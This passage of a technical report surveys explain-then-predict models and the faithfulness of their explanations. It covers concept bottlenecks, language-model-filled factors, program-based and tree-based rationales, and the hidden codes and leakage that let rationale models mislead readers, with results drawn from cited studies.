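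| Task | Label only | Joint model, label first | Pipeline, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 90.81% | 89.11% |
| Commonsense questions, three choices | 69.16% | 64.84% | 53.47% |
| Commonsense questions, five choices | 61.75% | 55.61% | 45.45% |

The pipeline scores slightly below the joint model on e-SNLI and 10 to 11 points below it on commonsense questions. One cause is that the explanations for the commonsense questions were not written to stand alone. For example, one question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The second network receives that explanation and the three choices, but not the question. Even with human explanations, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63% to 80.84%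 on the five-choice version. On e-SNLI, where workers had to write self-contained explanations, adding the original input raised accuracy by only one point.

The other cause is the quality of the generated explanations. On the five-choice questions, a classifier trained on human explanations found the right answer from 53.15% of the joint model's explanations and 45.45% of the pipeline's. Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude that a network needs to learn from the answers to write good explanations. But a joint model writes its answer before its explanation, so it can easily repeat the answer there, and some of its advantage could come from this label leakage.

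Wiegreffe and colleagues also examined whether the joint model's two outputs are connected. When they added random noise to the input, labels and explanations began to break down at about the same noise level. Removing the words that mattered most for the label also damaged the explanations, and vice versa. They describe these links as minimum requirements for faithfulness, but two outputs can depend on the same words without either being the reason for the other.

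### Do explanations discourage shortcuts?

Human explanations contain information about why an answer is right, so training on them might make a model rely less on misleading cues. In the original sentence pairs, for instance, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, and a model can score well by learning that association. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this idea in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by training over 700 models. They compared models that learned only the labels with models that also learned to write explanations, and tested both on cases where the usual cues point to the wrong answer.

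The benefit depended on the amount of training data. For one model, BART-base, explanations raised accuracy on these hard cases from 56.9% to 58.3% with 1,000 training examples, but lowered it from 80.7% to 77.9% with 100,000. Larger models within a family generally gained more. The content of the explanations also mattered. A larger version of BART did worse on the hard cases when given explanations that belonged to other examples than when given none.

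Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*, used models with 3 and 11 billion parameters and had better results than Ross and colleagues, whose largest model had 774 million. Explanations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% on sentence pairs that models cannot solve using the usual cues. Results were uneven on a test built around specific grammatical shortcuts. On one part of it, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 17.1% with explanations, while the larger model's rose from 24.3% to 53.9%.

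Model size may explain much of the difference between the two studies, since Ross and colleagues found that larger models gain more. In both studies, though, the models wrote the label before the explanation, so the results are evidence about whether explanations are good training material, and only indirect evidence about models that explain first.

### From pipelines to reasoning traces

A large language model can write its explanation before its prediction without a second network or a collection of human explanations. It writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. If a lender gave the model a loan file and asked for reasons and then a probability of default, the model would compute the probability from text that includes those reasons. Reasoning traces apply the idea behind Camburu's pipeline in this way.

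Unlike the predictor in a strict pipeline, the language model still has access to the file when it makes its prediction. Suppose the trace mentions only the two missed payments, and someone changes the card balances from 92% to 10% but keeps the trace word for word. The pipeline has to return 0.80 again, while the language model may return something lower. Access to the file avoids the problem with the hamburger question, but it also allows the model to make a prediction that doesn't depend on the trace.

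Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two possible meanings of a faithful trace. One is that the answer causally depends on the trace, which is possible only if the trace is written before the answer. The other is that the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer, which an explanation written afterwards could also do. A trace written before the answer can fail on both counts, and experiments are needed to measure how often it does.

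Siegel and colleagues found that models tend to give more confident predictions when they explain first, and attribute this to the prediction being based partly on the explanation. This could be a drawback in risk assessment, because a model that has just written the case for refusing a loan may return a more extreme probability than the applicant's file supports.

### Does the order change the answer?

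In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify documents and quote the evidence for their answers, testing both answer-first and evidence-first orders. They used 300 examples from each of five tasks.

| Task | GPT-4, answer first | GPT-4, evidence first | Gemini, answer first | Gemini, evidence first |
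|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.7% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific claims | 87.0% | 83.3% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Personal attacks in comments | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |
| Results of medical trials | 87.0% | 88.8% | 83.9% | 83.1% |
| Health claims | 83.5% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 81.9% |

Elbakian and Carton say that order does not matter, which fits their results for Gemini better than those for GPT-4. Gemini showed no significant differences between the two orders. GPT-4 was significantly more accurate when it answered first on reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims, by 3.6 to 5.2 points. On the two tasks with long documents (medical trials and health claims), asking for evidence in either order gave better results than asking for the answer alone.

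They report the quality of the quotations only for the evidence-first order. GPT-4 failed to produce any exact quotation in at most 2% of cases on three tasks, but in 15% on health claims and 40% on medical trials, where they used a different version of the model. On some tasks, the quality of the quotations helped identify wrong answers. On scientific claims, the overlap between GPT-4's quotations and the evidence people had marked was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.11 when it was wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1.

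*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) tested more directly whether order affects which evidence a model selects. Models wrote their explanation either before or after selecting passages as evidence. The overlap between the two selections, measured as the share of all selected passages that appeared in both, averaged 0.87. The paper attributes the remaining difference to the randomness with which language models generate text. These models' choice of evidence therefore depended mostly on the prompt and very little on the order.

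Explaining first can affect the explanation as well as the answer. In *FEANEL* (2025), GPT-4o classified errors in school essays better when it explained them first, but its explanations were worse. With one detailed example in the prompt, explaining first gave better results on nearly every measure, so a small change to the prompt can matter as much as the order.

*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters on a version of e-SNLI in which a picture replaces the first sentence. Without extra training, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 out of 100 on contradictions when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA scored higher when it answered first, at 75.6 compared with 62.4. After training on explanations in both orders, both models scored between 1 and 5 points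 higher on all three labels when they answered first.

The training also made the order matter less. Qwen-VL gave the same answer in both orders for 58.1% of contradictions before training and 93.5% afterwards. Liang and colleagues treat this agreement as a sign of faithful explanations, arguing that order should matter little if an explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. But a model that decides from the picture and ignores its explanation would also give the same answer in both orders, while one that relied on its explanation might well change its answer when the explanation came first.

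## How can named factors or written rules serve as the explanation?

In the free-text systems, a neural network turns the explanation into a prediction, and nobody can redo that step by hand. If the explanation is a list of named factors, a short formula can replace the network. If it is a program, a computer can run it to produce the prediction. A loan officer could then change one item and see the effect on the prediction.

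### Concept bottleneck models

The standard design comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept here is a property that people already have a name for, such as a bone spur on an X-ray. The model estimates a list of concepts from the input x and then predicts from those estimates alone:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The predictor f never receives x, so this is the strict form of explain-then-predict. Each training example must include the true concepts c as well as the outcome y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

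- Independent training fits g to estimate c from x, and separately fits f to predict y from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both together by minimising (loss on y) + λ × (loss on the concepts).

When λ is near zero, joint training produces an ordinary network with a narrow middle layer, and nothing makes the numbers in that layer match the factors they are named after.

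The main test used 36,369 data points from a study of knee osteoarthritis to predict the severity of the disease on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for a standard network without concepts. Predicting through concepts was therefore no less accurate than the standard network on this task. It was less accurate on a second task, identifying 200 bird species from 112 attributes, where the joint model got 19.9% of photographs wrong and the standard network 17.5%.

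The knee task is unusually favourable because radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade. No such list defines who will default on a loan. If a lender's list omits something important, f can't use it. A direct connection from x to the prediction would restore the missing information, but Koh and colleagues point out that it would then be impossible to change one concept cleanly, since the direct connection might carry the same concept.

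The main attraction of the design is that users can change the concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite the estimate, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimated concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not test this with practicing radiologists, who would sometimes make wrong corrections.

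Corrections help only if the number labelled "bone spur" tracks bone spurs. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, the number tracked them less well, and substituting the true concepts slightly increased the error. When all ten concepts were corrected, independent training gave the best results because f had learned from true concepts.

Concepts can also make a model less likely to rely on patterns that hold only in the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test photographs, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to provide this benefit.

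The opaque step is g. A radiologist can see that the model estimated a narrow joint space, but not what in the image led to that estimate. In the knee experiment, f was also a neural network, though a small one, so a person could test it by changing concepts but could not tell how it made predictions by reading a few weights.

### Factors filled in by a language model

Marking concepts on every training example is expensive, especially in long documents. McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, avoided it by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about medical records. An expert writes the questions, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Each answer becomes a factor fₙ, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and logistic regression, a simple linear model, learns a weight for each factor from past outcomes:

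p(y = 1) = σ(w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Here is the same calculation for the loan file, with three questions, invented weights and a constant w₀ of −0.9.

| Question | Answer | Weight | Prediction if the answer were no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the applicant miss a payment last year? | Yes | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Are card balances above 90% of their limits? | Yes | +1.7 | 0.43 |
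| Has the applicant had the same employer for over five years? | Yes | −0.6 | 0.88 |

The score is −0.9 + 1.2 + 1.7 − 0.6 = 1.4, and σ(1.4) is 0.80. Anyone with a calculator can check it, much as they could check the additive credit model that Rudin's group built for a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. If a clerk had typed 92% when the card balances were really 29% of their limits, the loan officer could change the second answer to no and get 0.43. The factors also show what the model cannot take into account. Two missed payments and ten both produce a yes, so they lead to the same prediction.

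The language model can also give a graded answer instead of a plain yes or no. McInerney and colleagues calculated one by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the result were 0.6 for the card question, that question's contribution would fall from 1.7 to 1.02 and the prediction would fall to 0.67. Graded answers improved results on all four of their tasks. They attribute this to the model's uncertainty being informative, although a graded answer can also carry information beyond what the question covers.

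Three of the tasks used hospital notes, with ten questions based on common diagnosis codes and two broader ones, such as whether the patient had a chronic illness. The fourth used chest X-ray reports; a radiologist wrote the questions, and the model used 105 factors. The scores below measure ranking quality, from 0.5 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Task | Factors from the language model | Factors from recorded diagnosis codes | Linear model on 30,000 word features | Clinical BERT |
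|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.626 | 0.645 | 0.694 | 0.661 |
| Death in hospital | 0.806 | 0.697 | 0.872 | 0.874 |
| Types of illness | 0.719 | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.820 |
| Findings in X-ray reports | 0.889 | not available | 0.952 | 0.991 |

On the hospital tasks, the dozen factors scored about 0.07 below the linear model on word features for readmission and death, and 0.11 below it for types of illness. They did better than the recorded diagnosis codes at predicting death in hospital. The X-ray comparison puts the factors at a disadvantage because the reports often state the finding outright, and a model that uses every word can pick it up.

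The readable weights led to some useful discoveries. One factor, which indicated air around the lung, counted against a finding of collapse, even though such air can cause part of the lung to collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who spot the air, which is an emergency, often don't go on to report the collapse. If so, the weight accurately reflects the model and how radiologists write reports, but is misleading about how the air affects the lung. In another case, the model predicted fluid in the lungs, contrary to the official label. The radiologist traced the prediction through its factors, reread the report and concluded that the model was right.

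How the language model answers each question remains opaque, which matters most when a question is close to the prediction itself. "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help to predict death, but the real explanation would stay inside the language model. The same problem would arise if a lender asked, "Is this applicant likely to struggle with repayments?" McInerney and colleagues recommend questions whose answers a reader can check against the record. A loan officer can confirm the two missed payments in seconds, although a busy officer may not do so.

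### Explanations that a computer runs

A program can serve as the explanation because running it produces the result. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a mixture of plain-language steps and code. A separate solver, such as a Python interpreter or a planning program, then ran the code to get the answer. This method beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks covering maths problems, planning, family relationships and questions that need several facts.

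Suppose a lender's policy is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year and whose card balances exceed 90% of their limits. From the loan file, a language model could write:

```
missed_payments = 2
card_use = 0.92
refuse = missed_payments >= 1 and card_use > 0.90
```

The computer returns "true", and would return "false" if card use were 0.10. The decision follows from these three lines, whatever else the language model computed while writing them. The method suits questions whose answers follow from known rules, but no known rule gives this applicant's chance of default, so a program that returned 0.80 would need weights from another source. If the language model made them up, running the program would guarantee only that the arithmetic was correct.

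The translation into code remains opaque, and the model may work out the answer before it writes any code. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, planning and logic problems. The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but 85% of the reasoning traces contained some solving, and most of those reached a complete answer.

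Usually the program then calculated the answer from scratch. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the trace, and 47 of those printed an answer they had not computed. When the trace's answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed an uncomputed answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that did their own search. Checking only the final answers would miss the problem whenever the trace was right.

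Warning the models against solving the problems reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the names, times and other values with placeholders, and supplying the real ones only when the program ran, removed 97% of it with no loss of accuracy. Amonkar and colleagues tested this with two models on two kinds of scheduling problem. A lender could similarly have the model write the refusal rule without seeing the 92%, so that it could not choose a threshold to suit this applicant. Someone would still have to check that the rule matched the policy.

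### Rationales based on a decision tree

Financial and medical data often come as tables, where a decision tree can predict an outcome through a series of comparisons. For the loan applicant, the path might be "missed payments above 0, card use above 90%, therefore default". This path is exact but terse, so *ReSS* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such paths to teach a language model to write fuller explanations.

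Yi and colleagues first trained a decision tree and kept the records that it classified correctly. GPT-4.1 received each record, its correct label and its path through the tree, and wrote a rationale that followed the path. Yi and colleagues added altered copies of the records, changing values only in ways that left the path the same. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write a rationale, followed by a label, using only the record. The finished model does not use the tree to make predictions.

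The table shows accuracy in per cent. The comparison models include other tree-based models, neural networks and language models that Yi and colleagues trained in different ways.

| Task | Size of test set | Decision tree | Best rival | ReSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loan approval | 62 | 78.49 | 81.72 | 82.80 |
| Good or bad credit risk | 100 | 72.40 | 77.00 | 77.67 |
| Default within two years | 1,645 | 77.45 | 79.35 | 80.12 |
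| Diabetes | 77 | 76.62 | 82.25 | 85.71 |
| Stages of Alzheimer's disease | 759 | 73.12 | 74.92 | 76.07 |

ReSS came first on all five, but its lead on the first two tasks is less than one applicant per test set. The result for default is more convincing. The home loan task also measures how well the model imitates a lender's past approvals, rather than how well it predicts risk.

None of the rationales invented a feature or a value, and fewer than 2% of the reasoning steps contained a wrong comparison. When Yi and colleagues replaced features mentioned in the rationale with "unknown", accuracy dropped sharply, while hiding unmentioned features made little difference. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the features named in the rationales, but weaker evidence that they depend on the rationales themselves, because the model still has the whole record when it chooses a label.

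The tree's path cannot be the full reason for the predictions either. On diabetes, ReSS was 9 points more accurate than the tree, so the two must have disagreed on at least 9% of patients. Yi and colleagues traced the improvement to medical and financial knowledge in GPT-4.1's rationales. When they replaced feature names with placeholders such as "Feature A", accuracy fell to about the tree's level. Nearly all of ReSS is therefore opaque. Nobody can follow how the language model gets from the record to the rationale, or how much it uses the rationale to choose the label. GPT-4.1 also knew the correct label when it wrote the training rationales, so Kumar and Talukdar's objection about revealing phrases applies here too.

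### One agent writes the rules, another applies them

RashomonLLM, which Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, introduced, writes its rules before it receives the case to be predicted. It gives three jobs to a language model:

1. An Explanation Agent studies labelled examples and writes a short list of conditional rules.
2. A Prediction Agent receives the rules and a new record, with instructions to base its prediction strictly on the rules.
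3. A Reflection Agent receives the mistakes and rewrites the rules that caused them.

The cycle repeats until the error stops falling. Li runs it many times with differently worded prompts, hiding a random 20% of the features in each round, and keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

RashomonLLM was used to predict whether viewers would click on a live stream. Its first rules for predicting a click required both a history of clicking and an expensive phone, and were right 66.8% of the time on a validation sample. The Reflection Agent dropped the phone requirement, which raised accuracy to 74.7%, and two further revisions raised it to 77.1%. On the test data, RashomonLLM also scored 77.1%, compared with 76.1% for the best specialised click-prediction model. In predicting which customers would leave a bank, it reached 92.1%, compared with 90.2% for the winner of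 a public competition on the same data.

Li concludes that explaining makes a model more accurate, which contradicts the usual assumption that it reduces accuracy. The results give this some support, because the quality of the rules clearly affects the predictions. On the bank data, the language model scored 90.3% without rules but only 83.8% with rules that had not gone through reflection. But in the live-stream test, a version with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the rules still scored 71.1%, where guessing would score 50%. Much of the Prediction Agent's accuracy evidently comes from the record itself.

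Li calls RashomonLLM's explanations faithful, but defines faithfulness in an unusual way, as how closely an explanation matches the true relationships between features and outcomes in the data. This report uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns what the model's prediction depended on. Suppose missed payments do make default more likely, and RashomonLLM writes a rule to that effect. The rule would be faithful in Li's sense even if the Prediction Agent ignored it and based the 0.80 on card balances.

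On simulated credit scores, which Li calculated from four features with a known formula, RashomonLLM's ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. That is impressive as a discovery about the data, but SHAP is designed to describe a model, and a model can rely on the wrong features. Li also proves that the closer an explanation is to the truth, the smaller the possible loss of accuracy for a model optimised to fit it, but the proof does not establish that a language model follows the rules in its prompt.

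How the Prediction Agent applies the rules is opaque, but a lender could examine it. The rules are short enough to turn into code, so the lender could run that code on past files and count how often the Prediction Agent's answers differ from the code's.

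## Is an explanation faithful because the prediction is made from it?

Many researchers regard an extract as a faithful explanation if the predictor received only that extract. Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction for this reason, however complex its final classifier is. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, describe extractive models in general as faithful by design. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, restricting the classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words were responsible for the result.

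The model computes ŷ = f(s(x)), where s is the selector and f is the predictor. The argument is correct about f but does not cover s, which reads the whole file. Lei and colleagues trained their selector without examples of correct rationales, so the training does not determine how it should choose.

### A code between the selector and the predictor

Suppose the words "last" and "same" appear in every file at the lender, so neither is evidence of risk. A good applicant's file might begin "No missed payments last year", for example. The selector reads the whole file, then keeps only "last" for the riskiest third of applicants, 80% of whom default, and only "same" for the others, 5% of whom default. (Overall, 30% default, as in the earlier example.) The predictor soon learns to return 0.80 for "last" and 0.05 for "same", so its prediction always matches the default rate of the applicant's group.

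Training rewards this arrangement. With the same penalties as before, keeping "last" for an applicant who defaults gives a total loss of 0.09, made up of 0.04 for the squared error, 0.01 for one word and 0.04 for two switches. Keeping "Two missed payments" gives a higher loss of 0.1276.

Researchers often describe the goal of such training as maximum mutual information. The mutual information between the outcome Y and the rationale Z is

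I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 30% of applicants defaulting, H(Y) is 0.88 bits. Knowing which word the selector kept reduces it to 0.43 bits, so the rationale provides 0.45 bits. Finding "last" somewhere in a file provides none, because every file contains it. All the information comes from the selector's choice.

*TEFM* (2026), a method for structured data, looks for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction. The paper argues that this forces the model to select only features that genuinely contribute to the decision. But the code needs only one word to preserve the prediction, so it meets this requirement too.

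A loan officer would notice that "last" is a strange reason, but a code can also use words that look like sensible reasons. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which a hidden classifier first classifies the whole text as positive or negative. The selector then keeps the three most positive words if the result is positive and the three most negative if it is negative. In the loan file, this could mean keeping "Two missed payments" for a negative result and "Same employer for nine years" for a positive one. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single network could learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, which would leave no visible sign of the first step.

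*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes two ways an explanation can mislead readers even when the prediction is made from it. In a "Trojan" explanation, the rationale encodes information in a way readers don't expect, such as in the position of the selected words. With a "dominant selector", the selector predicts the label from one passage and then selects a different passage that supports it. The paper's example is a film review that mentions Iran and says the reviewer was disappointed that the film was so short. The selector predicts a negative label because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, but selects "disappointed" as the rationale. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction.

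In the same way, a lender's selector could use an applicant's address to decide to pass only "Two missed payments" to the predictor. If the applicant complained, the lender could truthfully reply that the predictor never received the address.

### Evidence from trained models

These examples show that such codes are possible, but ordinary training might rarely produce them. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, found signs of a code in Lei and colleagues' model, which they trained on descriptions of beers' appearance. The model tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of the reviews begin with a colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a good score and others to signal a bad one. The model's accuracy on new reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. These results suggest a code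 but don't prove there was one, because a beer's colour may really affect its score.

Yu and colleagues call this failure degeneration. They produced a stronger case of it with a selector that first predicts the label from the full review and then uses that label to choose words. The predictor reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight selected words, compared with 87.1% from the full text. But a separate classifier reached 85.8% using only the words the selector left out. Some reviews may repeat their evidence, which would raise this figure, but accuracy was only 74.6% on the words left out by Lei and colleagues' model.

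Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the positions of the selected words reveal the prediction. They trained a new classifier to guess the model's answer from the mask alone. The table shows the percentage of its guesses that were correct.

| Task | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Topics of news articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
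| Sentiment of film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | no result | 54.2 |
| Findings of medical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | no result | 38.9 |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0 | 60.8 | no result | 58.4 |

Nearly all the results are above chance, although the new classifier was given no words. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors use the positions. The verdict might appear in different places in favourable and unfavourable film reviews.

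In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, Holvoet (2025) devised a more decisive test. The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim, which is nearly impossible without the claim. A classifier given only the passage was right 56% of the time. Holvoet penalised the selector for every word it took from the claim, until it took none. The predictors were still right 80% of the time when given a tenth of the text and 78% when given a fifth. The selector's choice of words from the passage must have carried information about the claim.

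Holvoet also gave the selections to an independent classifier that had trained on full texts, and defined

degree of unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of the independent predictor

with both predictors using the same rationales. On validation data, the two accuracies were 0.82 and 0.49, so the degree of unfaithfulness was 0.33. This measure may be somewhat too high, because a classifier used to full sentences could struggle with fragments even if they contained no code. The results without the claim do not depend on that comparison.

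Some models did much the same without the penalty. They selected from 2% to 94% of the claim, depending on their random starting points. Some that selected only 2% to 4% were still right about 75% to 77% of the time. Holvoet could not work out the code. One selection that led to a correct answer was little more than "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia" repeated. On a harder reading task, penalised models did only modestly better than chance, and the degree of unfaithfulness was at most 0.08. Holvoet tested only one type of extractive model, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

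Even where there is no code, people may be unable to tell how a selector works. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "piece" with "slice". When the prediction stayed the same, the selection still changed 33.5% of the time for Bastings and colleagues' model and 22.6% for Lei and colleagues'. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to the 40 expected from guessing.

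Zheng and colleagues also compare a rationale to the last internal layer of an ordinary image classifier. Like a rationale, that layer condenses the input and is all the final step receives, but few people would call it an explanation, because nobody understands the network that produced it.

### Leakage through named factors

A concept bottleneck model predicts from named factors, but those factors can still carry a code. They are usually probabilities, and small differences between them can convey information. A model might output 0.99 for "missed payments" when the card balances are high and 0.91 when they are low. A loan officer would read both as "yes", but the predictor could treat them differently.

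*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can happen even when the two parts are trained separately. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no, and a predictor that used only the true answers would be right 50% of the time. A predictor that used the model's concept probabilities was right 69% of the time, because those probabilities depend on how closely the image resembles a 4 or a 5, which reveals a good deal about which digit it is.

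Training the parts together can hide the fact that a factor is missing. In another test, the outcome was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated factors were present, but the model had a named score for only two of them. If those two are both present or both absent, the outcome is certain. Otherwise, "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The best possible ranking score from the true values of the two factors is therefore 0.875, where 1 is perfect. The model achieved 0.999, so its two named scores must have carried information about the third factor.

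Mahinpei and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by adding an unnamed score for the missing factor, but the named scores still contained information about that factor. Removing correlations between scores also failed, since uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. Rounding every score to yes or no removes the fine differences, but with enough questions, even meaningless ones, the yes-or-no answers still contained information about the image.

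*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are rarely complete. On a bird-identification task with only 22 concepts, a model trained to prevent leakage was right 47.61% of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73.31% of the time and identified the concepts about as well. It also responded properly when people corrected its concepts, because its training penalized mistakes it made when given all the correct concepts.

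Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five values that most influenced each model's predictions for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, about as many as two separately trained copies of the model without leakage share with each other. This is good evidence that the leaky model uses its concepts sensibly. But a gain of nearly 26 percentage points came from unnamed values, and a list of concepts doesn't show what those values represent. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but argues that it is still useful. That is reasonable for identifying birds, but a refused applicant could receive a list of factors that omits the one that decided the case.

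### Correlations that selection creates

Misleading correlations usually come from the data, but the selector can also create them, as Liu, Niu and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) paper. A word T may be unrelated to the outcome Y in the data, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the predictor learns only from texts in which the selector g chose that word, and P(Y | T, g) can be quite different. In the loan example, the probability of default is 0.30 when "last" is in the file and 0.80 when the selector kept "last".

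Liu and colleagues trained a selector to pick about 10% of each beer review without regard to whether this helped the prediction. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. When the researchers gave the same fragments to a predictor trained on full reviews, its accuracy was about 58%, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. It did much worse on new reviews, so overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples, explains part of the 95%.

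To look for such patterns in normally trained models, they added an attacker, a second selector that picks words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a good review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a bad one. The attacks often succeeded against Lei and colleagues' design, but some may have succeeded by using real evidence. For example, an attacker could make our applicant look safe by selecting "Same employer for nine years", which does count in the applicant's favour.

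Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to return 50% for whatever the attacker selected. After this, the attacks succeeded only about half the time, roughly as expected by chance. The overlap between selected words and human markings rose in all nine tests on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100. These text experiments used a single random starting point. Overlap with human markings also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

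The method can also distort the probabilities used in risk assessment. Suppose a phrase is real evidence of a good outcome, but the attacker finds it equally often in bad cases. The predictor is trained towards 1 on the good cases and 0.5 on the attacker's selections, so it outputs their average, 0.75. If the phrase is rarer in bad cases, the output is higher. The output is accurate enough to choose the right label, but a lender that needs an accurate probability of default would have to adjust it.

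### Other remedies

Yu and colleagues addressed this by adding an adversary that predicts the outcome from the discarded words. Training penalizes the selector unless the adversary's error exceeds the predictor's by a set margin. If the selector kept only "last", the adversary could still use the missed payments and card balances, so the penalty would apply. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* says this enforces comprehensiveness, meaning the rationale contains all the relevant information.

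In practice, it did so only in part. For the selector that predicted the label first, the accuracy of a classifier using the discarded words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, still far above chance. For Lei and colleagues' model, it fell only from 74.6% to 73.2%. People who read only the discarded words said they could not tell the outcome in 54.0% of cases with Yu and colleagues' full method, compared with 43.5% with Lei and colleagues' model.

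Even complete success would not rule out a code because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a selector can keep all the relevant evidence and add a signal. It could select the missed payments, the card balances and the nine years of employment from every file, plus the word "last" for bad risks and "same" for good ones. The discarded words would then be useless to the adversary, but the predictor could still rely on the signal alone, and the longer rationale would look more convincing.

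Separate training, as in FRESH, removes the incentive to develop a code, because the selector isn't trained to improve the final classifier's accuracy. But the importance scores come from a classifier that processed the full text, so the selection can still depend on that classifier's prediction, and the final classifier can learn to exploit this. FRESH's masks were less revealing than those of Lei and colleagues' model on four of the five tasks in the table, but predictions from them were still above chance on all five. Mahinpei and colleagues' 69% also came from separately trained parts.

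A method called FR makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, the part of a network that turns text into numbers. The encoder must also process full texts for the selector, which should make it harder for the predictor to overfit to meaningless fragments. In Liu and colleagues' beer tests, FR agreed with human markings better than Lei and colleagues' design in seven of nine cases. Adding the attacker to FR improved agreement in all nine, so sharing an encoder had probably not removed every meaningless pattern. The selector still reads the full text and can work out the answer before selecting a fragment.

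Holvoet instead penalised differences between the predictor's output and that of the independent classifier on the same selection. The average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 when models kept a tenth of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 when they kept a fifth. Some fall was to be expected, because the training targets nearly the same quantity as the measure. Stronger evidence is that the models now selected at least 60% of the claim every time. The penalty should discourage arbitrary codes, but it would not detect a dominant selector, because an independent classifier would also treat "disappointed" as negative, whether or not "Iran" was the reason for selecting it.

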